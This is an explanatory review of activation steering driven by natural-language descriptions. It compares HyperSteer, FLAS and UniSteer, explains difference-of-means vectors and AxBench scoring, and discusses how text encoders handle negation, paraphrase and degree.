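# Natural-language descriptions as controls for the internal states of language models

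## Activations, steering vectors and the move to text descriptions

Activation steering controls a language model by changing its activations, the intermediate results of its computation, while it runs. This changes the text the model produces but leaves its weights the same. In older methods, researchers work out the change from examples of the behaviour they want. Newer systems start from a short description, such as "Be helpful". *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, whose system is called FLAS) and *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each present a network trained to turn such a description into an edit of the model's activations. All three groups worked with open models of roughly one to nine billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

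### The residual stream and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, also copy information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

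An activation here means the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

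Researchers usually find out what an activation contains by using a linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. It multiplies each number in the activation h by the matching number in a learned weight vector w, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is, for example, toxic. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activations at that layer must contain the information in a form that a flat boundary can separate, but the model may not use it. Each new set of labels requires a new probe.

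### Steering vectors

A probe reads activations and leaves them alone. The simplest way to change them is to add a fixed vector v at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h' is the edited activation that the next layer receives, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength of the edit. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Steering is plausible because the layers already pass information by adding vectors to a common sum, the residual stream, so a researcher can add one too.

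The most common way to find v is to record the model's activations on examples with and without the behaviour, average each set, and subtract the second mean from the first. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used this difference of means for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their examples were multiple-choice questions with two answers. They ran the model on each question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. Everything before the letter is identical in the two runs, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels. This matters because a difference of means keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets. If the sycophantic examples were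 also longer, v would be partly a vector for length.

Suppose, to make the arithmetic visible, that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two examples with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). Two examples without it give (1, 2) and (1, 0), whose mean is (1, 1). Then v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). On a new prompt the model computes h = (2, 2). With α = 0.5 the edit gives

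h' = (2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 2.5)

and with α = −0.5 it gives (0.5, 1.5). The same vector can serve as a crude probe: the product of h with v is 2×3 + 2×1 = 8 before the positive edit, and 3.5×3 + 2.5×1 = 13 after it. Note that every activation receives the same shift of (1.5, 0.5), whatever the prompt and whatever the token.

Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every token position after the user's prompt. Llama 2 7B Chat warmly endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal when they added the sycophancy vector, and recommended a balanced diet when they subtracted it. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so they limited the range they used. *PERSONA* (2026) applies the same method to ten personality traits, one for each end of five dimensions that psychologists use.

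### A pair of prompts

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first form of control by words a little earlier. Its method, Activation Addition, makes a steering vector from a single pair of ordinary prompts. To push a model towards affection, the user types "Love" and "Hate". The software pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations that enter a chosen layer. It subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result near the beginning of the user's actual prompt. The method needs no training or dataset. An unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered one continued with a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer,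 over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the vector.

Activation Addition uses the words "Love" and "Hate" as examples rather than instructions. It takes the difference between the activations the two words produce, and the user hopes that this difference captures sentiment and little else. One pair is weak evidence that it does. Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, reported that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours and depended on the choice of prompts. They used hundreds of pairs instead to average out the noise. Turner and colleagues first claimed state-of-the-art results in reducing toxic text, but dropped the claim from a later version of their paper.

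### One dataset and one vector for each behaviour

This kind of reliability requires many examples. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions for each vector. They used existing datasets for five behaviours and had GPT-4 generate new ones for hallucination and refusal. Computing each vector took only about five minutes on a single graphics processor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, put the cost of one machine-written example below $0.00006, so a set of 144 costs less than a cent.

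The procedure for using steering vectors is more of a burden than the expense. Somebody has to decide beforehand which behaviours matter, produce a dataset and a vector for each, and then search for a steering strength that works. A user with a new requirement has to repeat these steps before seeing any effect.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can avoid the need for separate datasets. An SAE is a network that learns to reconstruct activations from many more directions than the activations have dimensions, under a penalty that keeps most directions inactive at any one time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and an automatic pipeline usually labels it. Users can then search the labels for one close to the behaviour they want. However, the SAE may not have learned a suitable feature, and a label may describe its feature badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAE features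 steer nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, once a supervised procedure selects and labels them. Poor selection and labelling therefore seem to explain much of the weak results that others had reported.

Another way to remove the separate datasets is to train a shared steering model, a single network that serves many behaviours because it takes the description as an input. HyperSteer computes a steering vector from the description, while FLAS and UniSteer move the activation in several small steps. The fixed edit h + αv is the special case of FLAS in which the direction depends only on the description. Training such a network takes far more data and computing than making a single vector, but it happens once, and afterwards a new behaviour needs only a sentence describing it. Of the twelve steering methods that Jin and colleagues tabulated, only HyperSteer and FLAS accept a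 new concept without further training.

### Where the words go

The phrase "steering with natural language" could refer to several different procedures. Take the description "Be concise".

In prompt steering, a user puts a description in the model's own prompt. The words become tokens with their own residual streams, and the model processes them along with the rest of the text, so nobody edits an activation. The prompt can be much longer than the description. Wu and colleagues, for example, had another language model expand each short concept into a full set of instructions, optionally with examples.

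Some methods, including Activation Addition and persona vectors, use the words only once, to build a vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector can be built starting from just a description of a trait. An automatic pipeline obtains responses that express the trait and responses that suppress it, then takes the difference of their mean activations. Steering uses only the resulting vector, so changing "concise" to "concise but polite" means running the pipeline again.

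In a shared steering model, a separate network takes a description as input and edits the activations of the model that writes the answer. The description, called a text condition, is not part of the answering model's prompt. Users can change the intervention by rewriting the description, without fitting a new vector.

Prompts and activation edits are separate methods that can be used together. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to answers that accept correction by humans. It was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt with instructions to give such answers, 0.83 with a steering vector, and 0.93 with both.

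### AxBench and its score

HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer all have results on AxBench, so AxBench's design affects most of the evidence about them. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Typical labels are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Most describe topics and types of text rather than dispositions such as honesty, and Wu and colleagues concede that the labels are biased towards single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. A good result on AxBench is therefore better evidence that a method can make a model bring up a topic than that it can change how the model behaves.

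The main dataset has 500 concepts for each layer tested. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which express it. GPT-4o-mini generated the examples that express the concept, and the model under test generated the rest by answering instructions normally. In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions for each concept while the method edits its activations at fourteen strengths. Half of the instructions are used to pick the best strength, and the other half are used to calculate the score.

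GPT-4o-mini is also the judge. It gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for concept expression (is the concept there?), for instruction following (is the response related to the instruction?) and for fluency. Wu and colleagues had tried a single overall rating, and found that the judge usually ignored the absence of the concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They needed the fluency rating because a heap of fragments on the right topics could otherwise do well. The AxBench score of a response is the harmonic mean of its ratings C, I and F:

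score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

One of their published examples asks for an explanation of natural selection, with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" as the concept. Under prompt steering, Gemma-2-9B likened evolution to an artist working on a sculpture, and the judge gave it 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Under weak steering with ReFT-r1, a method that learns its direction by training, the same model gave an ordinary explanation and received 0, 2 and 1. Applying the formula to these ratings would mean dividing by zero, so a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. This convention matches the formula's limit, since 1/C grows without limit as the concept rating C approaches zero. An ordinary average would have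 given the response 1.0.

The ratings are so coarse that a single response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Any average below 1 therefore means that some responses scored 0. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.178 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Every nonzero score is 1 or more, so at least 82% of the responses must have received a zero on one or more ratings.

The AxBench score does not measure some kinds of damage. The judge is told to base the second rating only on whether the response is related in topic, so a wrong response can still get a 2. Yang and colleagues object that AxBench checks for side effects only in instruction following and fluency, and not for harm to mathematical ability, knowledge or safety.

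AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in activations. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the four layers tested, linear probes scored 0.940 and difference-of-means vectors 0.942. As steering vectors, the same two kinds of direction scored 0.098 and 0.239, so a direction that detects a concept very well can evidently be nearly useless for steering.

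The gap between detection and steering reappeared when Wu and colleagues tried an early version of a shared steering model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to take a concept's description and predict the direction that ReFT-r1 had learned for it. For concepts left out of this training, the predicted directions in Gemma-2-2B were almost as good as the learned ones at detection (0.945 against 0.965) but worse at steering (0.415 against 0.509). In Gemma-2-9B, the detection score barely changed, while the steering score dropped from 0.630 to 0.466.

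## How trait labels and rules are put into words

A shared steering model learns from examples that pair an activation with a description, but few datasets include descriptions. Most contain scores, categories, choices between two answers, or rules that a program can check, and researchers have to turn these into sentences before training. HyperSteer and FLAS avoid most of this work because they train only on AxBench, where every concept already has a short description. For UniSteer, Shi and colleagues merged several datasets with different label types into one corpus of about 270,000 examples and converted every label into a text condition.

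### From a label to a training example

The examples of behaviour in the corpus come from three datasets. Persona Vectors, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, supplies responses that show traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. HelpSteer supplies answers that people scored for helpfulness and other qualities. HH-RLHF supplies pairs of answers in which a person chose the more helpful or less harmful one, as well as red-team conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Shi and colleagues used AxBench's set of 500 concepts for narrower concepts and RECAST for rules. Each RECAST instruction has up to five or ten constraints, such as a required opening phrase.

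Take a response from Persona Vectors in which a model answers a question malevolently. Its label is the category "evil". Shi and colleagues put such categories into the template "Be [trait]", which gives the text condition "Be evil." They then run the frozen target model, say Qwen2.5-7B, over the finished text. The model writes nothing at this stage. It processes the existing response token by token, as though it had produced each token itself, and Shi and colleagues record its activations at selected layers and at selected tokens of the response. Each training item has four parts:

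(activation, text condition, layer, token position)

Restricting the items to response tokens makes sense, because the question before an evil answer can be innocent. But every selected token in the response is paired with the same sentence. An evil answer also contains commas and articles, so many of the activations paired with "Be evil." probably have little to do with evil.

The trait label "Be evil." reads like an order, but in the corpus it describes an existing response. Rules are longer. One example from Shi and colleagues, "The response should be concise, harmless, and end with the specified phrase", combines several requirements in a single condition.

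### What the template leaves out

The most obvious loss is degree. HelpSteer's annotators scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, while an HH-RLHF label records only which of two answers somebody preferred. Shi and colleagues state that they converted scores with short templates, but they do not print the template or a cut-off. Suppose, for illustration, that any score of 3 or more becomes "Be helpful.", and that the preferred answer in a pair does too:

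| Answer | Original label | Text condition |
|---|---|---|
| A, from HelpSteer | helpfulness 4 out of 4 | Be helpful. |
| B, from HelpSteer | helpfulness 3 out of 4 | Be helpful. |
| C, from HH-RLHF | preferred to another answer | Be helpful. |

Answer C may be the better of two poor answers, and might have scored 1 on HelpSteer's scale. When all three answers have the same condition, the network can only learn the mixture of activations that goes with it. A user who wants answers like A rather than B cannot specify this in words, because training never connected the difference to different wording. Strengthening the edit does not help, because it pushes activations harder towards the same mixture.

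The condition also leaves out some context. A list of drug doses may be harmless in reply to a nurse and dangerous in reply to someone in distress, yet the condition "Be harmless." is the same in both cases. The loss is only partial, because the target model processed the question before the response and the activation can still contain information about who was asking.

It can also be unclear who is supposed to have the trait. The implied subject of "Be evil." is the assistant. But when a novelist asks for a villain's monologue, a helpful assistant writes one full of evil sentiments, and in a red-team conversation the hostile party is usually the human. A label such as "harmful" could describe the request, the reply or the topic, but in each case the template turns it into an instruction about the assistant's character. Many AxBench descriptions have no such subject. For example, "Phrases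 indicating time indicators or duration" describes a kind of text.

Finally, labels can be wrong. Annotators disagree about which answer is more helpful, a response labeled evil because a model was told to write an evil one may be a mild refusal, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of AxBench's concepts depends on the machine-written SAE labels they are based on. A score gives some hint of how clear a case was, but after conversion, doubtful and obvious cases have the same sentence.

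### Three ways to encode the sentence

The steering network cannot use a sentence directly, so a condition encoder first turns it into one or more vectors.

UniSteer uses Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text embedding model, which represents a whole text as one vector so that a computer can compare texts. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Qwen3 Embedding*, the model adds an end marker to the text, processes everything through 28 layers, and outputs the last layer's vector of 1,024 numbers for that marker. Training moved each query's vector closer to those of relevant documents and further from those of other texts, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Shi and colleagues freeze the embedding model and train only a linear layer that fits its output to the width of their own network. They mention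 "condition embeddings" but don't specify whether the steering network receives the single vector or one vector for each token.

FLAS encodes the description with the target model's own token embedding, first two layers and final normalisation step, all of them frozen. This produces one vector per token, which the steering network uses through cross-attention. For each activation, it calculates a weight for every token of the description and adds up the tokens' vectors in those proportions. When Jin and colleagues disabled cross-attention, so that the description could no longer affect the activations, the AxBench score on held-out concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.109. The steering network receives "not" and "evil" as separate vectors, but two layers can do little to combine the words' meanings, so the steering network presumably has to do much of that itself. Jin and colleagues did not report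 a comparison with a deeper encoder.

HyperSteer's encoder starts as a copy of the target model without the last few layers, and Sun and colleagues train all its weights along with the rest of HyperSteer. In a test with ten concepts, starting from the copied weights instead of random ones raised the score for unseen descriptions from 0.582 to 0.623, and for seen ones from 0.601 to 0.733. Increasing the encoder from 2 layers to 20 raised the score for unseen descriptions from 0.549 to 0.623, but for seen ones only from 0.707 to 0.733. Extra depth therefore seems to matter most when the wording is new. However, ten concepts are very few, and HyperSteer's layers also read the target model's activations, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to language.

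On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS, which uses a frozen encoder, scored 1.025 on seen AxBench concepts and 1.015 on unseen ones. HyperSteer, which uses a trainable encoder, scored 0.742 and 0.608. The systems differ in too many other ways for these scores to settle which kind of encoder is better, but they show that a frozen encoder can generalise well to new AxBench concepts. These concepts are a lenient test of language understanding, though, because their meaning rarely depends on a word like "not".

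### Why a frozen encoder limits the edit

Write the edit as a function f of the activation h and the encoded condition Enc(c). If two conditions have the same encoding, then

f(h, Enc(c₁)) = f(h, Enc(c₂))

for every activation h, however long the steering network trains. A trainable encoder can escape this, because training can move the two encodings apart whenever the examples call for different edits. With a frozen encoder, the distinction is lost before the steering network begins its work.

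An encoder seldom gives two different sentences identical vectors, so the distance between the vectors is what matters. For two vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so a cosine of 0.96 gives a distance of √0.08, or about 0.28. A network can learn to treat even sentences this close as opposites, but it needs examples of both, paired with different activations. Without such examples, it is likely to treat an unfamiliar sentence much like the nearest familiar one.

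This is a real worry for "Do not be evil." Shi and colleagues print only affirmative conditions. If the corpus contains few negated traits, the nearest familiar sentence to "Do not be evil." may well be "Be evil." A better encoder would not be enough to fix this. As a caption, "Do not be evil." is true of almost every ordinary response, whether it is about cooking, tax law or ethics, so it is not clear which activations it should go with. A user would probably do better to name the behaviour they want, such as "Be harmless."

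### Negation and word order in text embeddings

Embedding models can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase about a polar bear study. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth gave a tie. With bge-base-en-v1.5, the sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the negation and 0.88 to the paraphrase.

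Models do better on average than in this example. On a larger set of sentences that people had judged nearly equivalent, eight general-purpose models picked the paraphrase over the negation 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao also used a harder test with three candidates that mix negations with antonyms, so a model must treat "not bad" as close to "good", for example. The same models averaged 59% on this test, compared with 33% for guessing.

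Neither Cao's tests nor the report by Zhang and colleagues covers how well UniSteer's encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, handles negation. The most closely related models Cao tested are two from the GTE-Qwen series, which Zhang and colleagues name as the predecessor of Qwen3-Embedding. On the harder test, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 82% and the 1.5-billion version scored 55%. UniSteer's encoder is smaller than both, but it is newer and scores higher than the 1.5-billion version on general benchmarks, so its size alone doesn't show how well it handles negation.

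*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way embedding models learn. They represent words by the contexts they appear in, and opposites appear in similar contexts. But part of the apparent problem comes from how researchers test for it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces nearly all the words. "Be evil" and "Do not be evil" share two of their four distinct words, whereas "Be evil" and "Act with malice" share none. An embedding model that responds strongly to wording will therefore place the reversal closer to the original, whatever else it has encoded. Frias found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and one to administer it to them. When Frias compared reversals and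 paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine encoder set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer 79% to 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because the test used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

The vector thus often contains the information about negation, although cosine similarity hides it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found the same in the text encoders of models that match text to images. Adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Cao recovered some of the hidden information by weighting each number in the vector separately. With weights learned from 200 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter GTE-Qwen model's score on the harder test rose from 55% to 72%.

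This is encouraging for UniSteer, which does not compare conditions by cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues train a linear layer on top of the encoder, and that layer could learn the same kind of re-weighting. To do so, it would need examples of negated traits, which are missing from the corpus. The frozen encoder seems to make negation harder to learn, but not impossible.

The form of the negation also matters. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compared search models on sentences negated with "not", with an affix as in "unhappy", or only by implication, and all the models did best with "not". Trait words are often negated with an affix, as in "harmless", one of UniSteer's examples.

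Word order has been studied less. The closest evidence comes from *The Sound of Absence* (2026), which tests models that match text to audio. It swaps which of two sounds a query excludes, reversing the meaning but keeping the same words. The embeddings of the two versions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 in one family of models and 0.90 in another model. Similarly, *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image–text model gave an image a similarity of 0.27 to "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 to "dog but not giraffe". The text encoders in such models learn mainly from short captions, so a general text embedder may do better. Still, someone who writes "Be brief but not rude" has reason to check that the system does not treat it as "Be brief and rude".

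Degree is also a weak point. Frias tested a small embedding model that a working system used to detect changes in instructions. In one set of examples, the model placed every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" closer to the original than any faithful rewrite. It handled changes of quantity nearly as badly. The word-overlap problem affects these results too, but they suggest that a more careful template, such as "Be helpful, 3 out of 4", could restore the lost scores only if the encoder also represented "3 out of 4" and "4 out of 4" differently enough to be useful.

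### Paraphrase

Ideally, two sentences with the same meaning would produce the same edit. Embedding models handle paraphrase better than negation, though still imperfectly. *PTEB* (2025) had language models paraphrase the texts in standard benchmarks and measured how much the scores fell. On tests of semantic similarity, five embedding models lost an average of 3.9 points out of 100. The largest Qwen3 embedding model fell from 84.9 to 79.9.

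Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They varied the instruction that tells the model its task, such as classifying the sentiment of a tweet, and tried about 40 wordings for each of eleven tasks. For most of the models, the standard deviation of scores was typically a moderate 2% to 6% of the mean. It reached 30% to 45% in a few combinations of model and task, all with models from the BGE family. The study varied the task instructions rather than the text being embedded, so it bears on UniSteer only indirectly. Shi and colleagues do not mention giving their encoder a task instruction.

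A loss of a few points on a benchmark is not enough to predict how much an edit would change, because the steering network can amplify or shrink small differences between encodings. Someone would have to measure the change in the steered model's output.

### The Persona Vectors pipeline

UniSteer's templates reduce a label to two or three words. In the Persona Vectors method of Chen and colleagues, a capable language model expands a trait's name and short description into pairs of instructions for the target model, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. It also writes questions likely to bring out the trait and a rubric for scoring the answers.

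*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the pipeline to 240 traits, with five pairs of instructions for each. The target model answers questions under both instructions in each pair, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). The researchers then average the activations over all response tokens and take a difference of means, as in contrastive activation addition. Here, though, the model writes whole answers instead of choosing between two letters.

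*Persona Matters* (2026) computed vectors from the average over the response, the average over the prompt's tokens, and the prompt's last token alone, but its reported experiments use only the response average. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sampled three answers to each of 40 questions per trait, and chose a layer based on how strongly the answers expressed the trait while remaining coherent.

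Expanding a description into full instructions can restore much of what a template discards, such as who has the trait, how strongly and in what situations. Using five pairs of instructions also makes the vector less dependent on any one phrase than in Activation Addition, which used a single pair of prompts. The scores provide a way to check the labels. *The Assistant Axis* kept a trait only if enough pairs of instructions led to scores at least 50 points apart. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used the method on 53 traits with 40 questions each, so it scales reasonably well. However, the vector now depends on how the writing model interprets the description. If its instructions for "sycophantic" are mostly about flattery, a user who cares about models giving way under pressure may get the wrong vector.

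When Shi and colleagues add the Persona Vectors responses to their corpus, they shorten the detailed instructions back to brief conditions. For example, they give responses generated from detailed instructions about malice the condition "Be evil."

### Does the wording change the result?

In one of a few direct tests of persona vectors, *PERSONA* used different language models to write contrasting instructions from the same trait descriptions, then applied the resulting vectors to Llama-3-8B. The vectors remained effective, even when compact open models wrote the instructions. This suggests that the exact phrasing of the instructions matters little, at least for broad personality traits and when the trait description stays fixed.

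The form of the text seems to matter more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for evil from models without instruction training, using character descriptions, dialogue or narration. All three forms produced vectors that worked, but the vector from descriptions raised the average evil score by 21.5 points in dialogue tests, 11.2 in description tests and only 6.7 in narration tests. Scores for individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 23 and 31 points.

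The UniSteer paper reports no paraphrase test. It would be easy to run one by keeping the model, questions and edit strength fixed, replacing "Be evil." with "Act with malice." and then "Do not be evil.", and comparing the trait scores. The existing results can't replace this test because Shi and colleagues evaluate evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are also traits in the training corpus. The scores therefore mostly measure how the system responds to conditions from its training.

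HyperSteer and FLAS are evaluated on descriptions that were absent from training, which is a stronger test, but the new descriptions closely resemble the old ones in style. Of ten held-out descriptions that Sun and colleagues list, four begin with "references to" and most of the others are similar noun phrases about the content of a text. Good scores on these do not show that a plain request such as "Be concise" would work equally well.

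## Networks that turn a description into an intervention

A condition encoder turns a description into vectors, and a steering network then turns those vectors into an edit. Researchers train the steering networks in HyperSteer and FLAS to produce edits that make the model likely to write a response showing the described concept. Shi and colleagues instead train UniSteer on recorded activations.

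### Learning from output text

Each training example consists of a user's prompt x, a description, and a response y that answers the prompt and shows the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses. The frozen model processes the prompt and response as usual up to layer 20, where the steering network changes the activations. The remaining layers then work from the changed activations and produce a probability for each token of y. The loss adds up how surprising those tokens were:

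L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y, edited activations)

Suppose the description is "numerical references" and the next token of the response is "90". If the unedited model gives this token a probability of 0.05, the token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. An edit that raises the probability to 0.40 reduces that to about 0.9. Backpropagation through the frozen upper layers computes how each number in the edit affected the loss, and training then adjusts only the steering network.

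With this method, nobody needs to know the correct activation, and neither system needs examples without the concept. But the loss falls whenever y becomes more likely, even if the intervention is only imitating GPT-4o-mini's style, which has nothing to do with the description. When Sun and colleagues trained on responses from Gemma-2-2B itself, steering worked less well. They suspect that Gemma's responses were poorer examples, or that the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, gives higher scores to text like its own.

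### HyperSteer's three variants

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network. It outputs a single steering vector Δ, which is added to the language model's hidden state h at every token position (h' = h + Δ). Sun and colleagues built three variants that differ in what the hypernetwork receives besides the description.

The description-only variant processes the description, and a small final network converts the last token's vector into Δ. Δ is an ordinary steering vector, except that it comes from a description instead of examples. It is the same for every user prompt.

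In the variant with the prompt appended, the hypernetwork processes the description and the user's prompt as one text, so Δ can depend on the prompt. In the cross-attention variant, the target model processes the prompt first, and each layer of the hypernetwork then attends to the target model's layer-20 activations instead of the prompt's text, with separate attention weights for each token of the description.

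| System | Unseen descriptions, Gemma-2-2B | Unseen, Gemma-2-9B | Seen, Gemma-2-2B | Seen, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| Description with prompt appended | 0.480 | 0.760 | 0.547 | 0.842 |
| Cross-attention | 0.608 | 0.934 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | – | – | 0.509 | 0.630 |

On Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer's description-only variant does about as well as ReFT-r1 on descriptions seen in training, so one network can replace hundreds of separately trained vectors. The variant with cross-attention does better on descriptions it has never seen than ReFT-r1 does after training on those concepts.

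All three variants receive the same description, so the large gain from cross-attention must come from fitting the edit to the prompt. Cross-attention evidently improves edits in general without making unseen descriptions easier to handle. On Gemma-2-2B, the gap between seen and unseen descriptions is 0.139 with the description alone and 0.134 with cross-attention. On Gemma-2-9B, cross-attention widens the gap from 0.118 to 0.157.

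The hypernetwork also seems to use the prompt rather crudely. Sun and colleagues plotted the attention weights and found that nearly all the description's tokens put most of their weight on the same few prompt tokens. The hypernetwork may extract little more than the prompt's general type, such as a coding question or a request for advice.

Learning from output text did not cause the gain either. In a test with ten concepts, Sun and colleagues trained one description-only network on output text and another to copy the vectors that ReFT-r1 learned. On unseen descriptions, the text-trained network scored 0.340 and the copying network 0.375. The difference means little with so few concepts, but it gives no reason to think that training on text produces better vectors from the description alone.

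### Vectors that resemble each other

If HyperSteer makes good use of the words, different descriptions should produce clearly different vectors. Sun and colleagues generated 250 vectors for each of ten unseen concepts and compared them by cosine similarity. With cross-attention, vectors for the same concept were very similar, but vectors for different concepts also resembled each other somewhat. This resemblance between concepts was much weaker when the vectors were generated from the description alone.

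Sun and colleagues attribute the resemblance to shared templates and phrasing in the prompts. Many AxBench descriptions begin alike, but the description-only network receives the same descriptions, so their wording can't be the whole explanation. The users' prompts are a more likely source, because only the cross-attention network receives them. Alternatively, part of every vector may push the model towards GPT-4o-mini's style, which all the training responses share. The study does not separate these explanations, but under any of them, some of the edit does not come from what is distinctive about the description.

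### How FLAS moves an activation

FLAS replaces the single vector with a velocity field v(h, t, c). This is a network that takes the current activation h, a time t and the description c, and outputs the direction and speed at which the activation should move. The activation follows the equation

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

from time 0 until the flow time T, which sets the strength of the edit. Jin and colleagues approximate the path by Euler's method. They divide T into N equal steps and keep the velocity constant within each one:

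hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Their standard setting is T = 2 and N = 3, so each step lasts 2/3. Suppose again that activations have only two numbers and that the model computes h₀ = (2, 2). With made-up velocities, the edit could go as follows:

| Step | Time | Velocity | Velocity × 2/3 | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | 2/3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) |
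| 3 | 4/3 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (4, 5) |

The next layer receives (4, 5). If the velocity had stayed at its initial value, the activation would have ended at (5, 2). The network calculates each velocity from the activation's current position, so it can correct the path along the way. Other tokens in the same response start from other activations and can follow different paths.

The velocity network is a single block, built like one extra layer of the target model. It adds a representation of the time to the activation, brings in the description through cross-attention and earlier tokens through self-attention, and then applies a feedforward network. The project's code, published under the GitHub account flas-ai, therefore takes the description ("Talk like a pirate") and the prompt ("Tell me about your day.") as separate inputs.

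For Gemma-2-2B, the block has 98 million trainable parameters, compared with 2.6 billion for HyperSteer. However, the block has to run three times for every new token, which makes generation about 1.5 times slower. HyperSteer makes prompt processing 3.5 times slower but adds almost no time after that, because it computes its vector only once.

### Random flow times and the diversity penalty

Jin and colleagues draw the strength T at random between 0.5 and 2 for each training step, so the network is trained on a range of strengths. A user can then adjust T without retraining. Values up to 4 also work to some extent, though on Gemma-2-2B the average fluency rating at T = 4 is only about 0.85 out of 2.

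They also add a diversity penalty to the loss. For each example in a training batch, they average the velocity in the last step over all tokens. They then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of examples with different descriptions, and add 0.1 times the mean similarity to the loss. For example, average velocities of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 6/10 = 0.6, so if this were the only pair, the penalty would be 0.06.

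The penalty is meant to stop the network from settling early on one edit that suits every description moderately well. But it applies regardless of what the descriptions mean. AxBench includes both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". If two such labels appeared in the same batch, the penalty would push their edits apart as if they were unrelated, even though the network should treat paraphrases alike. The text loss has the opposite effect when the responses are similar, so the harm may be slight.

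### What the scores and ablations say about the words

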